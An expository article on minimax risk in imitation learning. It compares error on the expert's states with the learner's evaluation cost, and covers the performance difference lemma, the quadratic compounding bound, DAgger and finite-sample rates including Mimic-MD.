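# Minimax risk in imitation learning: error on the expert's states and error on the learner's own states

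## The two error measures and the minimax risk

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Engineers train robots and driving systems this way. Developers also use it to train a small language model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, as Viano, Moulin and colleagues note in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026). The simplest method, behavior cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. It fits a policy to the recordings, treating each situation as an input and the expert's action as the right answer.

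A policy's actions affect which situations it faces later. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar situation, where the next action may be worse. Researchers call this compounding error. A policy can therefore predict the expert's actions very well on the expert's recordings and still do badly when it acts. Since at least 2010, theorists have tried to quantify how badly it can do, usually with worst-case guarantees, which statisticians write as minimax risks.

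### Two averages over two sets of states

Suppose a car has to keep to its lane. The state $x_h$ at step $h$ is the car's distance from the lane centre (a fuller model would add heading and speed). The action $u_h$ is how far the steering moves the car sideways during that step. The dynamics $f$ turn a state and an action into the next state, $x_{h+1}=f(x_h,u_h)$. An episode lasts $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the horizon. The expert policy $\pi^\star$ is a good driver who always takes the same action in the same state. The learner receives $n$ demonstrations, each a full episode of states and actions, and returns a learned policy $\hat\pi$.

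In the setting of *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), the learner receives only the recordings. It does not know $f$, cannot practice driving the car, and cannot ask the expert what to do in a state missing from the recordings. Viano and colleagues call this offline imitation, as opposed to interactive imitation, where the learner may ask such questions.

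Expert risk is the learned policy's prediction error on the states the expert visited:

$$R_{\text{expert}}(\hat\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x_h\sim\pi^\star}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat u_h\sim\hat\pi(x_h)}\,\|\hat u_h-\pi^\star(x_h)\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The expert risk of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ is the sum, over all steps, of the root-mean-square distance between its action and the expert's. The mean at each step is over the states the expert reaches at that step and any randomness in the policy. A policy that is off by 0.01 at each of 100 steps has an expert risk of 1. Dividing by the number of steps $H$ would give 0.01, so normalisation matters when comparing theorems. The expert's actions produce the states, while $\hat\pi$ only proposes actions that are never carried out.

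For evaluation risk the learned policy does drive. Fix a cost $c(x,u)$ for each step, say the car's distance from the lane centre, up to a maximum of 1. Then

$$R_{\text{eval}}(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}c(x_h,u_h)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}c(x_h,u_h)\Big].$$

The first average is over the evaluation distribution, the states that $\hat\pi$ reaches when it chooses the actions, and the second is over the expert's distribution. Simchowitz and colleagues call evaluation risk the "execution error". They assume that costs change by at most $\delta$ when the state or action moves by $\delta$ and lie between 0 and 1, so evaluation risk cannot exceed $H$. It is negative if the learner beats the expert. Papers that use rewards instead of costs, such as that of Viano and colleagues, subtract the learner's total from the expert's, which is equivalent because a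 reward is a cost with the sign reversed.

A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose the car obeys $x_{h+1}=x_h+u_h$ and starts every episode exactly in the centre. The expert steers back by half of any offset, $u=-x/2$, but no offset ever occurs, so every state and action in the demonstrations is zero. Three learned policies, $\hat u=0.01+kx$, share a small bias to the right and differ only in $k$, their response to an offset. The bias represents a real learner's fitting error. With $H=100$, the risks are as follows.

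| Response to an offset | Expert risk | Evaluation risk | Evaluation risk after cutting the bias to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers back by half ($k=-0.5$) | 1 | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| Ignores it ($k=0$) | 1 | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| Steers slightly outward ($k=0.1$) | 1 | 82.3 | 37.4 |

All three policies are equally good on the expert's states, because the expert only visits $x=0$, where $k$ makes no difference. When the policies drive, the one that steers back settles 0.02 from the centre, and the one that ignores offsets drifts steadily away. The policy with $k=0.1$ steers outward, so the disturbance grows by a tenth at every step and the cost reaches its maximum at step 27. A hundredfold better fit makes the other two policies' offsets a hundred times smaller, but it only delays the outward-steering policy's maximum cost to step 74.

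Real driving systems show the same pattern, though less cleanly. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) compared a policy that learned only from logs of human driving with two that trained in simulation on states they had reached themselves. The log-trained policy was the most accurate on held-out logs, with a mean absolute trajectory error of 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. But it did worst in a driving simulator, where it settled into a good lane position in 5 of 24 test scenarios, while the other two did so in all 24. These figures are only proxies for the two risks, since the simulator tests are pass-or-fail and begin from small deliberate offsets.

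*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from adapting an open-source driving model. Longer offline imitation gave the lowest prediction error in its family of variants but also added the most at-fault failures. This evidence is weaker, because the change in overall driving score was within the noise and the team ran most of these variants only once.

The gap is not inevitable, either. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a policy trained purely offline, on about 3.3 hours of autopilot demonstrations, that drives autonomously on simulated roads for hours without a collision. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) attributes success to whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy will meet. The CARLA policy doesn't fit this explanation well, since it sometimes returns to the road after large deviations even though its training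 data contained no recoveries. A policy's behavior outside its data depends partly on luck, as with $k$ in the table, and a guarantee must also cover the unlucky cases.

### The minimax risk as a game

Minimax risk is the best guarantee available when one does not know which problem one faces. For either of the two risks, written $R$, it is

$$M^{\mathbb A}(R)=\inf_{A\in\mathbb A}\ \sup_{(\pi^\star,f)\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat\pi)\big],$$

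where inf and sup are the minimum and maximum, for cases where no exact best or worst exists. Simchowitz and colleagues read this as a zero-sum game. The learner moves first and commits to an algorithm $A$, a complete recipe with a policy to return for every possible set of demonstrations. The adversary looks at the recipe and picks an instance, a pair of expert and dynamics, from the instance class $\mathcal P$. Chance then draws the starting states, and with them the $n$ demonstrations. The learner pays the expected risk of the policy it returns. The adversary knows the recipe but not the draw, so it cannot wait for an unlucky set of demonstrations and then choose the instance to match.

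*Super-Nash Performance* (2019) recounts that Abraham Wald's statistical theory of 1950 already treated the statistician's problem as a game against Nature.

If the adversary had to move first and name one expert and one car, the learner would return that expert, and both risks would be zero. *Learning Minimax Estimators via Online Learning* (2020) notes that the reversed game usually has value zero. It becomes interesting only when the adversary may name a probability distribution over instances and keep the actual draw secret. The learner then minimizes its average risk under that distribution. An average over instances never exceeds the worst of them, so this minimum is a lower bound on the minimax risk. Many lower-bound proofs use this argument. They find a handful of instances whose demonstrations look alike, choose one at random, and show that no algorithm does well on average. *Dynamically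 Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains that when the game has an equilibrium, the adversary's distribution is the "least favorable prior" and the minimax algorithm is a best reply to it.

The learner can also randomize its actions. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) illustrates the benefit with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who must reveal their choice first loses the full stake in the worst case, but one who picks heads or tails at random breaks even on average. Randomizing cannot lower expert risk as defined above, because replacing a random action with its mean never increases the average squared distance to the expert's action. That argument does not apply to evaluation risk, where randomizing might help.

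The minimax rule has many critics. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) objects that it treats every situation with extreme pessimism, as though Nature reacted to one's choice regardless of the evidence about which cases are plausible. This is a strong objection to choosing actions by the rule. It matters less for a lower bound, which shows only that no algorithm in the class can guarantee better performance on every instance. The typical instance may still be easy. Rare disasters can also make an expectation large, so some results bound the probability of a large cost instead.

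### Which algorithms and which instances

Every minimax risk depends on two sets, and a theorem can change completely when either of them does.

Restricting the algorithm class $\mathbb A$ gives the learner fewer algorithms to choose from, so the minimax risk rises or stays the same. The largest class is the unrestricted one, which Simchowitz and colleagues define to include algorithms whose policies remember the whole episode and track the time step. A lower bound for this class depends only on what the learner cannot know. The most restricted class contains only proper algorithms, which return only policies that the expert could have in the instance class. Algorithms that return simple policies fall in between. A simple policy is memoryless and has a smooth mean action and noise whose distribution does not depend on the state. When the candidate experts are smooth and deterministic, with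 suitable limits on smoothness, every proper algorithm also returns simple policies.

Shrinking the instance class $\mathcal P$ gives the adversary fewer choices, so the minimax risk cannot increase. A lower bound for one class therefore holds for every class that contains it, and an upper bound holds for every subclass. Proving that imitation fails on one well-behaved class is enough to show that it can fail, but leaves open whether it would succeed on a smaller class, such as one with more informative demonstrations.

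Because $\mathcal P$ is a set of pairs, it can contain a lorry with a lorry driver and a sports car with a sports-car driver without containing the lorry driver in the sports car. Each expert handles its own vehicle well, but a learner that copies the wrong expert may end up with a mismatched pair that is not in the class. If $\mathcal P$ had only one possible $f$, the learner would in effect know the dynamics, and Simchowitz and colleagues observe that it could then restrict itself to policies that keep that system stable. They do let the learner know the distribution of starting states, which only makes their lower bounds stronger.

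### Two games with different payoffs

Expert risk and evaluation risk give two games with the same moves and chance draws but different payoffs, so the best strategies may differ. Suppose the learner has just two algorithms. One fits the demonstrations closely and has a worst-case expert risk of 1 and a worst-case evaluation risk of 80. The other is more cautious, and its worst-case risks are 5 and 10 respectively. The close-fitting algorithm is best in the expert game, whose value is 1, and the cautious one is best in the evaluation game, whose value is 10. Neither algorithm achieves both values.

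This conflict arises in the systems that Simchowitz and colleagues construct. A policy that always outputs zero would keep every candidate system stable, since each settles down without input, but it would poorly imitate experts whose actions are not zero.

Even if no single algorithm attains both minimax values, a gap between them implies a gap between the two risks of one algorithm on one instance. Let $m$ be the value of the expert game and $M$ the value of the evaluation game, over the same class of algorithms. An algorithm that is optimal in the expert game has expected expert risk at most $m$ on every instance. Its worst-case evaluation risk is at least $M$, because $M$ is the smallest worst case that any algorithm in the class can achieve. So on some instance its expert risk is at most $m$ while its evaluation risk is at least $M$ (or arbitrarily close to it), and the ratio of evaluation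 risk to expert risk is at least $M/m$ (or arbitrarily close to it).

The converse does not hold, since a small $M$ does not guarantee a low evaluation risk for the best imitator. In the example above, $M/m$ is only 10, but the close-fitting algorithm has an evaluation risk of 80.

If a theorem restricts the algorithms when defining the minimax evaluation risk but not the minimax expert risk, the gap between the two might come from the restriction. Simchowitz and colleagues rule this out for their constructions by proving that proper algorithms achieve the same minimax expert risk as unrestricted ones.

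### The performance difference lemma

What connects the two risks is an identity that Viano and colleagues trace to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). It uses the Q-function, the expected cost from now on after taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. For the learned policy,

$$Q_h^{\hat\pi}(x,u)=c(x,u)+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{h'>h}c(x_{h'},u_{h'})\ \Big|\ x_h=x,\ u_h=u\Big].$$

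The performance difference lemma is then

$$R_{\text{eval}}(\hat\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{x_h\sim\pi^\star}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat u_h\sim\hat\pi(x_h)}\Big[Q_h^{\hat\pi}(x_h,\hat u_h)-Q_h^{\hat\pi}(x_h,\pi^\star(x_h))\Big].$$

This looks odd at first, because the left side is about the learned policy's driving and the states on the right are all the expert's. The proof is a matter of changing drivers. Let the expert drive the first $h$ steps and the learned policy the rest, and call the expected total cost $J_h$. Then $J_0$ is the learned policy's cost and $J_H$ is the expert's, so

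$$R_{\text{eval}}(\hat\pi)=J_0-J_H=\sum_{h=1}^{H}(J_{h-1}-J_h).$$

In the neighbouring terms $J_{h-1}$ and $J_h$, the expert drives before step $h$, so the costs so far agree and the car is in a state drawn from the expert distribution. At step $h$ the learned policy acts in one and the expert in the other, and from step $h+1$ the learned policy drives in both. The two totals therefore differ by the difference in $Q_h^{\hat\pi}$ between the two actions, averaged over the expert's states. Summing over $h$ gives the lemma. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) proves a version for endless episodes with discounted rewards by averaging one policy's Bellman equation (cost now plus expected cost later) over the states the other policy visits.

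Evaluation risk is therefore also a sum of one-step errors on the expert distribution, but it weights each error by its effect on the total cost, whereas expert risk weights it by its size. In the lane-keeping example, all three policies have a bias of 0.0001. Under the policy that steers back, this slip at the first step alone adds 0.0002 to the total cost, because half of the offset disappears at each step. Under the policy that ignores offsets, it adds 0.0099, because the car stays displaced for the remaining 99 steps. Under the policy that steers outward, it adds 1, which is ten thousand times the slip. Summing the corresponding terms for all 100 steps gives the evaluation risks in the last column of the table.

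If one knew that the learned policy's Q-function changes by at most $L$ when the action changes by 1, the lemma would give a bound at once. Each term is then at most $L$ times the distance between the two actions, and an average distance never exceeds a root-mean-square one, so

$$R_{\text{eval}}(\hat\pi)\le L\cdot R_{\text{expert}}(\hat\pi).$$

$L$ is just under 2 for the policy that steers back and 99 for the one that ignores offsets. Even this is only an inequality, because a mistake with no effect on cost adds to expert risk but not to evaluation risk, and a mistake that happens to improve on the expert reduces the total.

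The learner does not know $L$, because the Q-function in the lemma is that of the learned policy under the true dynamics, which are also unknown to it. The Q-function also changes with the policy, so an adjustment that improves the fit on the expert's states can alter the policy's behaviour elsewhere and increase the harm from every remaining error. $L$ can be very large, too. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a memoryless policy can meet a standard bound on supervised error and still have that error grow like $2^H$. Because the Q-function is unknown, some theorists guard against the worst one in a class, which sets up a different game, between the learner and a discriminator.

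One can also swap the roles of the two drivers in the proof, with the learned policy going first and the expert taking over. The result is the form that Viano and colleagues use:

$$R_{\text{eval}}(\hat\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{x_h\sim\hat\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat u_h\sim\hat\pi(x_h)}\Big[Q_h^{\pi^\star}(x_h,\hat u_h)-Q_h^{\pi^\star}(x_h,\pi^\star(x_h))\Big].$$

The Q-function is now the expert's, which a small error often changes much less, because a good driver soon corrects it. In the lane example, its $L$ is below 2 whatever the learner does. But the states are now the learner's own. At an offset of 1, the outward-steering policy with the original bias moves the car another 0.11 outward, while the expert would bring it back by 0.5. The demonstrations contain no such state. An interactive learner can visit it and ask the expert what to do. An offline learner has only the expert's states,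 and on those it needs the Q-function of a policy that nobody has yet run.

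## Discrete actions: from the quadratic bound to exact rates, 2010 to 2021

We don't know the learned policy's Q-function in advance, but we can assume the worst case. Costs lie between 0 and 1, so a single action at step $h$ can change the total cost by at most $H-h+1$, the number of steps left. This is enough to prove Ross and Bagnell's bound, which grows with the square of the horizon (*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, 2010).

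The bound applies to discrete actions, such as turning left, going straight or turning right. Such actions have no natural distance between them, so theorists use zero-one loss, which is 1 if the predicted action differs from the expert's and 0 otherwise.

### The quadratic bound and its worst case

Let $\varepsilon_h$ be the probability that the learned policy's action differs from the expert's at step $h$, in a state drawn from the expert distribution, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_h$ over the $H$ steps. Expert risk is a sum over steps, so here it equals $H\varepsilon$.

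Now take the performance difference lemma in its first form, with the expert's states and the learned policy's Q-function. The difference in $Q_h^{\hat\pi}$ is zero when the two actions agree and at most $H-h+1$ when they do not. Therefore

$$R_{\text{eval}}(\hat\pi)\le\sum_{h=1}^{H}(H-h+1)\,\varepsilon_h\le H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon_h=\varepsilon H^2 .$$

The bound is quadratic in $H$ because the learner can make a mistake at any of $H$ steps, and each mistake can affect up to $H$ steps. Evaluation risk is thus at most $H$ times expert risk.

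For the worst case, imagine a mountain road with a cliff. The expert never leaves the road and pays nothing. One wrong action sends the car over the edge, and it then pays 1 at that step and at every later one. Suppose the learner errs with probability 0.01 at each step and $H=50$. On the expert's states it makes 0.5 mistakes per episode on average. When it drives, it is still on the road after $h$ steps with probability $0.99^h$, so its expected cost is

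$$\sum_{h=1}^{50}\big(1-0.99^h\big)\approx 10.9 .$$

The bound is $0.01\times 50^2=25$. It is higher because the last step of its derivation counts every mistake as if it happened at the start of the episode. The bound is exact when mistakes do happen there. For example, a learner that errs with probability 0.5 at step 1, and never afterwards on the expert's states, also has an average error of 0.01, and its expected cost is $0.5\times50=25$. No better bound is possible from $\varepsilon$ and $H$ alone, except that evaluation risk cannot exceed $H$. With the constant error of 0.01, an episode of 500 steps costs about 402, while the formula gives 2,500, which is more than the maximum possible cost of 500.

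Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, recall two earlier tight examples. In Ross and Bagnell's example, the learner's total cost is $(1-\varepsilon H)$ times the expert's, plus $\varepsilon H^2$. This is the expected cost of a learner that incurs a cost of $H$ with probability $\varepsilon H$ and otherwise does as well as the expert. In Kääriäinen's (2006) example, the learner predicts a sequence from its own previous output. The formula for this example gives about 9.4 expected mistakes for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $H=50$, a little below the cliff's 10.9. It describes a system in which a second slip cancels the first, so quadratic growth can persist even with some chance of recovery.

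### Recoverability and DAgger

A cliff is an extreme case, since a good driver can usually correct one wrong turn of the wheel. Ross and colleagues put this into a bound by using the other form of the lemma, with the learner's own states and the expert's Q-function. Suppose that for every step, state and action,

$$Q_h^{\pi^\star}(x,u)-Q_h^{\pi^\star}(x,\pi^\star(x))\le\mu .$$

One wrong action then adds at most $\mu$ to the total cost, provided that the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Later papers call this $\mu$-recoverability. Let $\tilde\varepsilon$ be the learned policy's average zero-one error on the evaluation distribution. Each disagreement contributes at most $\mu$ to the lemma's sum, so

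$$R_{\text{eval}}(\hat\pi)\le\mu H\tilde\varepsilon .$$

On the cliff road $\mu$ is $H$, so the bound is quadratic again. In the lane-keeping example, an action that leaves the car 1 further out than it should be adds less than 2 to the total cost, however long the episode. If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, $\mu$ is at most 1. With $\mu=2$, $H=50$ and an error of 0.01, the bound falls from 25 to 1.

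The comparison flatters the new bound, though, because ordinary demonstrations don't reveal $\tilde\varepsilon$. Ross and Bagnell had already proposed two ways to train on the learner's own states. One trains a separate policy for each step, in order, on the states that the earlier policies produce. This is impractical for long episodes. The other slowly replaces the expert with a random mixture of learned policies, some of which may be bad. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the simpler procedure that Ross and colleagues put in their place:

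1. The expert performs the task, and the learner fits a first policy to the recordings.
2. The current policy performs the task. For every state it reaches, the expert names the action they would have taken there, but the learned policy keeps control.
3. The learner adds these states and answers to all its earlier data and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, say $K$ times in all, and the learner returns whichever policy does best on validation data.

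In an optional variant, the expert controls some randomly chosen steps in early rounds, because the first policies can be so bad that they mostly visit irrelevant states.

Collecting data in this way does not obviously lead to a good policy, since every new policy visits new states. The proof treats training as a repeated game. In round $i$ the learner commits to a policy $\pi_i$, and its loss function $\ell_i(\pi)$ is then the error of any policy $\pi$ on the states that $\pi_i$ visits. A learning rule is called no-regret if its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight:

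$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ell_i(\pi_i)\le\min_{\pi}\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ell_i(\pi)+\gamma_K,\qquad \gamma_K\to0 .$$

The left side is the average of each policy's error on its own states, which is the quantity one wants to control. If $\varepsilon_K$ denotes the minimum on the right, then at least one of the $K$ policies does no worse than the average, so its error on its own states is at most $\varepsilon_K+\gamma_K$. Fitting to all past data is a no-regret rule when the loss is strongly convex (curved like a bowl, so the best fit is unique and stable). If that loss is also never smaller than the zero-one loss, then after roughly $\mu H$ rounds some policy has evaluation risk at most $\mu H\varepsilon_K$ plus a constant. This version of the theorem assumes unlimited episodes in each round. With a fixed number of episodes per round, Ross and colleagues need on the order of $\mu^2H^2$ rounds.

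The weak point is $\varepsilon_K$, which is small only if a single policy in the learner's class can match the expert on the pooled states of all rounds, including the unusual states that the early policies reached. A class may contain a policy that imitates the expert well on a clear road but none that can also reverse out of a ditch.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a linear controller that steers from a tiny image of the track. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger's policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each, while the mixture method still fell about twice a lap after 20. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the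 data contained no examples of how to act next to one. The gain was smaller on handwriting recognition, where the learner's earlier outputs affect only a small part of each input. The share of characters recognized correctly rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

### From error rates to numbers of demonstrations

Both bounds take the error rate as given. They do not show how many demonstrations a learner needs to reach it, or whether a better algorithm could avoid the factor $H^2$. The tight example of 2010 does not settle these questions, because it only exhibits one bad policy with a small $\varepsilon$. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that behavior cloning matches the expert perfectly on that example after a single demonstration.

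Their paper finds the minimax evaluation risk for finite problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps. The next state may depend on chance as well as on the action, and the expert may act differently in the same state at different steps. Two 2021 papers by Rajaraman, Han and colleagues continue this work. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* studies a learner that knows the dynamics, and *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* studies one that can query the expert.

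The table gives the rates for deterministic experts, leaving out constants and logarithms. With live queries, $n$ is the number of episodes in which the learner may query the expert. The last column evaluates the upper bound at $S=10$, $H=50$, $n=1000$ and $\mu=2$, and is good only for rough comparisons between rows.

| What the learner has | Assumption | Upper bound | Lower bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
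| Demonstrations | none | $SH^2/n$ | $SH^2/n$ | 25 |
| Live queries | none | $SH^2/n$ | $SH^2/n$ | 25 |
| Demonstrations | $\mu$-recoverability | $SH^2/n$ | $SH^2/n$ | 25 |
| Live queries | $\mu$-recoverability | $\mu SH/n$ | $\mu SH/n$ | 1 |
| Demonstrations and known dynamics | none | $\min\{H\sqrt{S/n},\,SH^{3/2}/n\}$ | larger of $SH/n$ and $H^{3/2}/n$ | 3.5 |

### States missing from the sample

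The upper bound in the first row comes from plain behavior cloning. The learner copies the expert's action wherever some demonstration visited the same state at the same step, and does anything at all elsewhere. It can therefore err at step $h$ only if the expert's state at that step is missing from all $n$ demonstrations. If the expert is in state $x$ at step $h$ with probability $p$, the chance that a new episode visits $x$ then and no demonstration did is $p(1-p)^n$. This is small for common states, which some demonstration almost surely covers, and for very rare states, which hardly matter. It is largest at $p=1/(n+1)$, where, by the calculation in the *Supplement for "Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning"* (2020), it is at most $4/(9n)$. Adding up the $S$ states gives

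$$\mathbb E[\varepsilon]\le\frac{4S}{9n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb E\big[R_{\text{eval}}(\hat\pi)\big]\le\frac{4SH^2}{9n}.$$

With 10 states, 50 steps and 1,000 demonstrations, the expected error rate is at most 0.0044 and the expected evaluation risk is at most 11.1. These bounds do not depend on the number of actions, because observing a deterministic expert's action once is enough to know it.

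A randomizing expert is harder to copy. The natural method is to play each action as often as the expert did in that state, which is equivalent to minimizing log loss. But even with a single state, the error in the estimated action distribution shrinks only like $\sqrt{A/n}$, and substituting this into the quadratic bound would give a far worse rate.

Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this with a thought experiment. They imagine that the expert's random choices were written out in advance, as a long list of actions for each state and step, and that the demonstrations used up the entries in order. A policy that plays the first entry of every list does as well as the expert on average. Another policy plays the first entry wherever the demonstrations reveal it and guesses elsewhere, and on average it does as well as the learner that copies frequencies. The two policies act identically until an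 episode reaches a state where the demonstrations did not reveal the first entry. This happens with probability at most $SH\log n/n$ and lowers the total reward by at most $H$. The evaluation risk is therefore at most of order $SH^2\log n/n$, only a logarithmic factor worse than for a deterministic expert.

For the lower bound, the adversary constructs a problem with one bad state. An episode that enters this state never leaves and incurs a loss of 1 at every step. Of the other states, $S-2$ are rare, with probability $1/(n+1)$ each, and one has the remaining probability. In any of these other states, the expert's action incurs no loss and leads to a fresh random draw from them, while every other action incurs a loss of 1 and leads to the bad state. The adversary picks the expert's action at random, separately for every state and step, and does not tell the learner.

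A given rare state is missing from the demonstrations of a given step with probability at least $1/e$, or about 37%. The missing states at each step therefore have a total probability of about $S/(en)$. In such a state the learner can only guess, and it is wrong with probability at least one half. Over the first half of the episode, the chance of meeting a missing state is of order $SH/n$ (until it approaches 1), and a wrong guess there loses at least $H/2$ in reward, so the expected loss is of order $SH^2/n$. In the example with 10 states and two actions, this argument gives a lower bound of about 0.9, while the upper bound is 11.1. The two bounds depend on $S$, $H$ and $n$ in the same way, but their constants differ by a factor of about twelve.

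Because of the same guesses, any learner has an expert risk of at least order $SH/n$ in the worst case, and behavior cloning achieves this rate. The expert game therefore has a value of order $SH/n$, and the evaluation game has one of order $SH^2/n$. The factor of $H$ between them comes from the problem class rather than from a poor choice of algorithm.

### What a live expert is worth

The lower bound also holds for a learner that can run $n$ episodes itself and ask the expert for the right action in every state it reaches. DAgger therefore cannot beat behavior cloning in the worst case, which is surprising after the kart and Mario experiments. In the construction behind the bound, the learner reaches the rare states only by chance while following the expert. Any other action takes it to the bad state, where it learns nothing useful for the rest of the episode. The most informative strategy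 is therefore to follow the expert throughout, which yields the same data as $n$ ordinary demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues caution that a worst-case result does not make behavior cloning the better method on the structured problems that arise in practice.

The 2021 paper on interaction separates such problems from the cliff by assuming $\mu$-recoverability, under which a learner that can query the expert live can achieve the rate $\mu SH/n$. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this with the no-regret argument behind DAgger, using one episode per round. The expert is the best policy in hindsight and has zero loss, so $\varepsilon_K$ is no longer an obstacle.

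For a deterministic expert, the rate follows from counting mistakes. A learner that remembers every answer never errs twice in the same state at the same step. There are $SH$ pairs of state and step, so it makes at most $SH$ mistakes over $n$ episodes, or $SH/n$ per episode. It then returns a policy that picks one of its $n$ successive versions at random for each new episode. On its own states, this policy makes at most $SH/n$ mistakes per episode on average, and each mistake lowers the expected return by at most $\mu$.

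Once $n$ is at least $SH$, no algorithm does better by more than a constant or logarithmic factor. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this by multiplying all rewards in the 2020 instances by $\mu/H$. Falling off the cliff then reduces the total reward by at most $\mu$, and the lower bound shrinks from $SH^2/n$ to $\mu SH/n$.

This also explains why the 2020 and 2021 results do not conflict. In the 2020 construction, even the expert cannot leave the bad state, so $\mu$ is about $H$. Substituting $\mu=H$ into the 2021 rate gives $SH^2/n$, exactly the earlier bound. The 2020 problem class includes problems in which mistakes cannot be repaired, and the adversary chooses one of them. The 2021 class excludes these problems when $\mu$ is small, and live queries then reduce the risk by a factor of $H/\mu$.

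Without live queries to the expert, recoverability does not help in the worst case. The adversary adds one action that escapes the bad state. The expert would take it at once, so the expert loses only about one step of reward after a wrong action, and the instance satisfies the recoverability assumption for every $\mu\ge1$. But the expert never enters the bad state, so the demonstrations do not show which action escapes it. If there are at least $H$ actions, even a policy that tries a different one at each step has at best an even chance of escaping within $H/2$ steps, and the risk is again of order $SH^2/n$. An interactive learner that enters the bad state can ask the expert which action to take.

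The condition on the number of actions matters because, with only two actions, a learner that acts at random in unfamiliar states would leave this particular trap after about two steps. The theorem does not cover such cases, and it does not settle what happens when $\mu$ is less than 1. It does establish that an expert's ability to recover does not help an offline learner unless the learner can find out how the expert recovers.

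### One rule for every step

The error bound can also lose a factor of $H$ without queries or recoverability. In the finite problems above, the expert may follow a different rule at every step, so the learner must learn $H$ separate policies, each from only $n$ examples. The 2021 paper on interaction compares this with a case in which the rule stays the same. The paper describes each state and action by $d$ numerical features, and the expert chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of features. The learner knows the features but not the weights.

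When each step has its own weights, behavior cloning has an evaluation risk of order $dH^2/n$ up to logarithms. When all steps share the same weights, Rajaraman and colleagues obtain $dH/n$. They treat each demonstration as a single example whose input is the sequence of states and whose label is the expert's sequence of actions. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that the learner gets at least one action wrong in an episode driven by the expert. The learner and expert act identically until their first disagreement, so the evaluation risk is at most $\gamma H$. After $n$ demonstrations, $\gamma$ is about $d/n$ with $d$ shared weights and about $dH/n$ with separate weights, since there are then $dH$ weights to learn.

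Mistakes do as much harm in both cases, but the shared rule makes them rarer because each demonstration supplies $H$ examples of it. Part of the quadratic growth therefore comes from how much the learner has to learn, an idea that the log-loss bounds of 2024 take much further.

### Known dynamics and Mimic-MD

A learner with an accurate simulator still sees only the expert's demonstrations, but it can work out where any policy of its own would lead. For this setting, Rajaraman and colleagues designed Mimic-MD (MD stands for minimum distance), an algorithm for imitating deterministic experts.

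Mimic-MD splits the demonstrations into two halves and considers only policies that copy the expert exactly in every state seen in the first half. Learner and expert behave identically as long as an episode stays within those states, so only episodes that leave them can add to the evaluation risk. The algorithm uses the second half to estimate how often, at each step, the expert has already left those states and is in a given state taking a given action. Because the dynamics are known, it can compute the same frequencies for any candidate policy, and it returns the candidate whose frequencies are closest to the estimates.

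The rate follows from the accuracy of the estimates. Suppose one estimates the frequencies of $S$ outcomes from $n$ samples, and the outcomes have total probability $m$. The errors then add up to about $\sqrt{Sm/n}$. Matching all episodes would mean $m=1$, with an error of $\sqrt{S/n}$ per step and $H\sqrt{S/n}$ in total. Mimic-MD has to match only the episodes that have left the familiar states, and by step $t$ these have a probability of at most about $St/n$. The error at step $t$ is therefore about

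$$\sqrt{\frac Sn\cdot\frac{St}{n}}=\frac{S\sqrt t}{n},$$

and summing over $t$ gives $SH^{3/2}/n$. This is the smaller of the two bounds once $n$ exceeds $SH$. Rajaraman and colleagues conjecture that ordinary methods, which match the expert's overall state frequencies, cannot achieve it, because they may depart from the expert even where the demonstrations show what to do. (Replay estimation later built on the same use of simulated episodes.)

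The 2021 paper on known dynamics shows that Mimic-MD can be run efficiently and that $H^{3/2}$ is the right power, both of which were unclear in 2020. It rewrites the optimization as a convex program solvable in polynomial time, and proves that the risk is at least of order $H^{3/2}/n$ for problems with three or more states. With two states, the $H^{3/2}$ drops to $H$, up to a logarithmic factor. These papers leave the exact joint dependence on $S$ and $H$ open for larger $S$, since none of their lower bounds contains the product $SH^{3/2}$.

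The lower bound uses a problem with a junction. An episode usually stays in a waiting state, but at each step it moves to the junction with probability $1/n$. There the expert turns either towards a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or towards one that gives no reward. The adversary tosses a separate coin for each step to decide which way the expert turns. For about 37% of the steps, no demonstration shows the expert at the junction, so the learner cannot tell which way the expert would turn.

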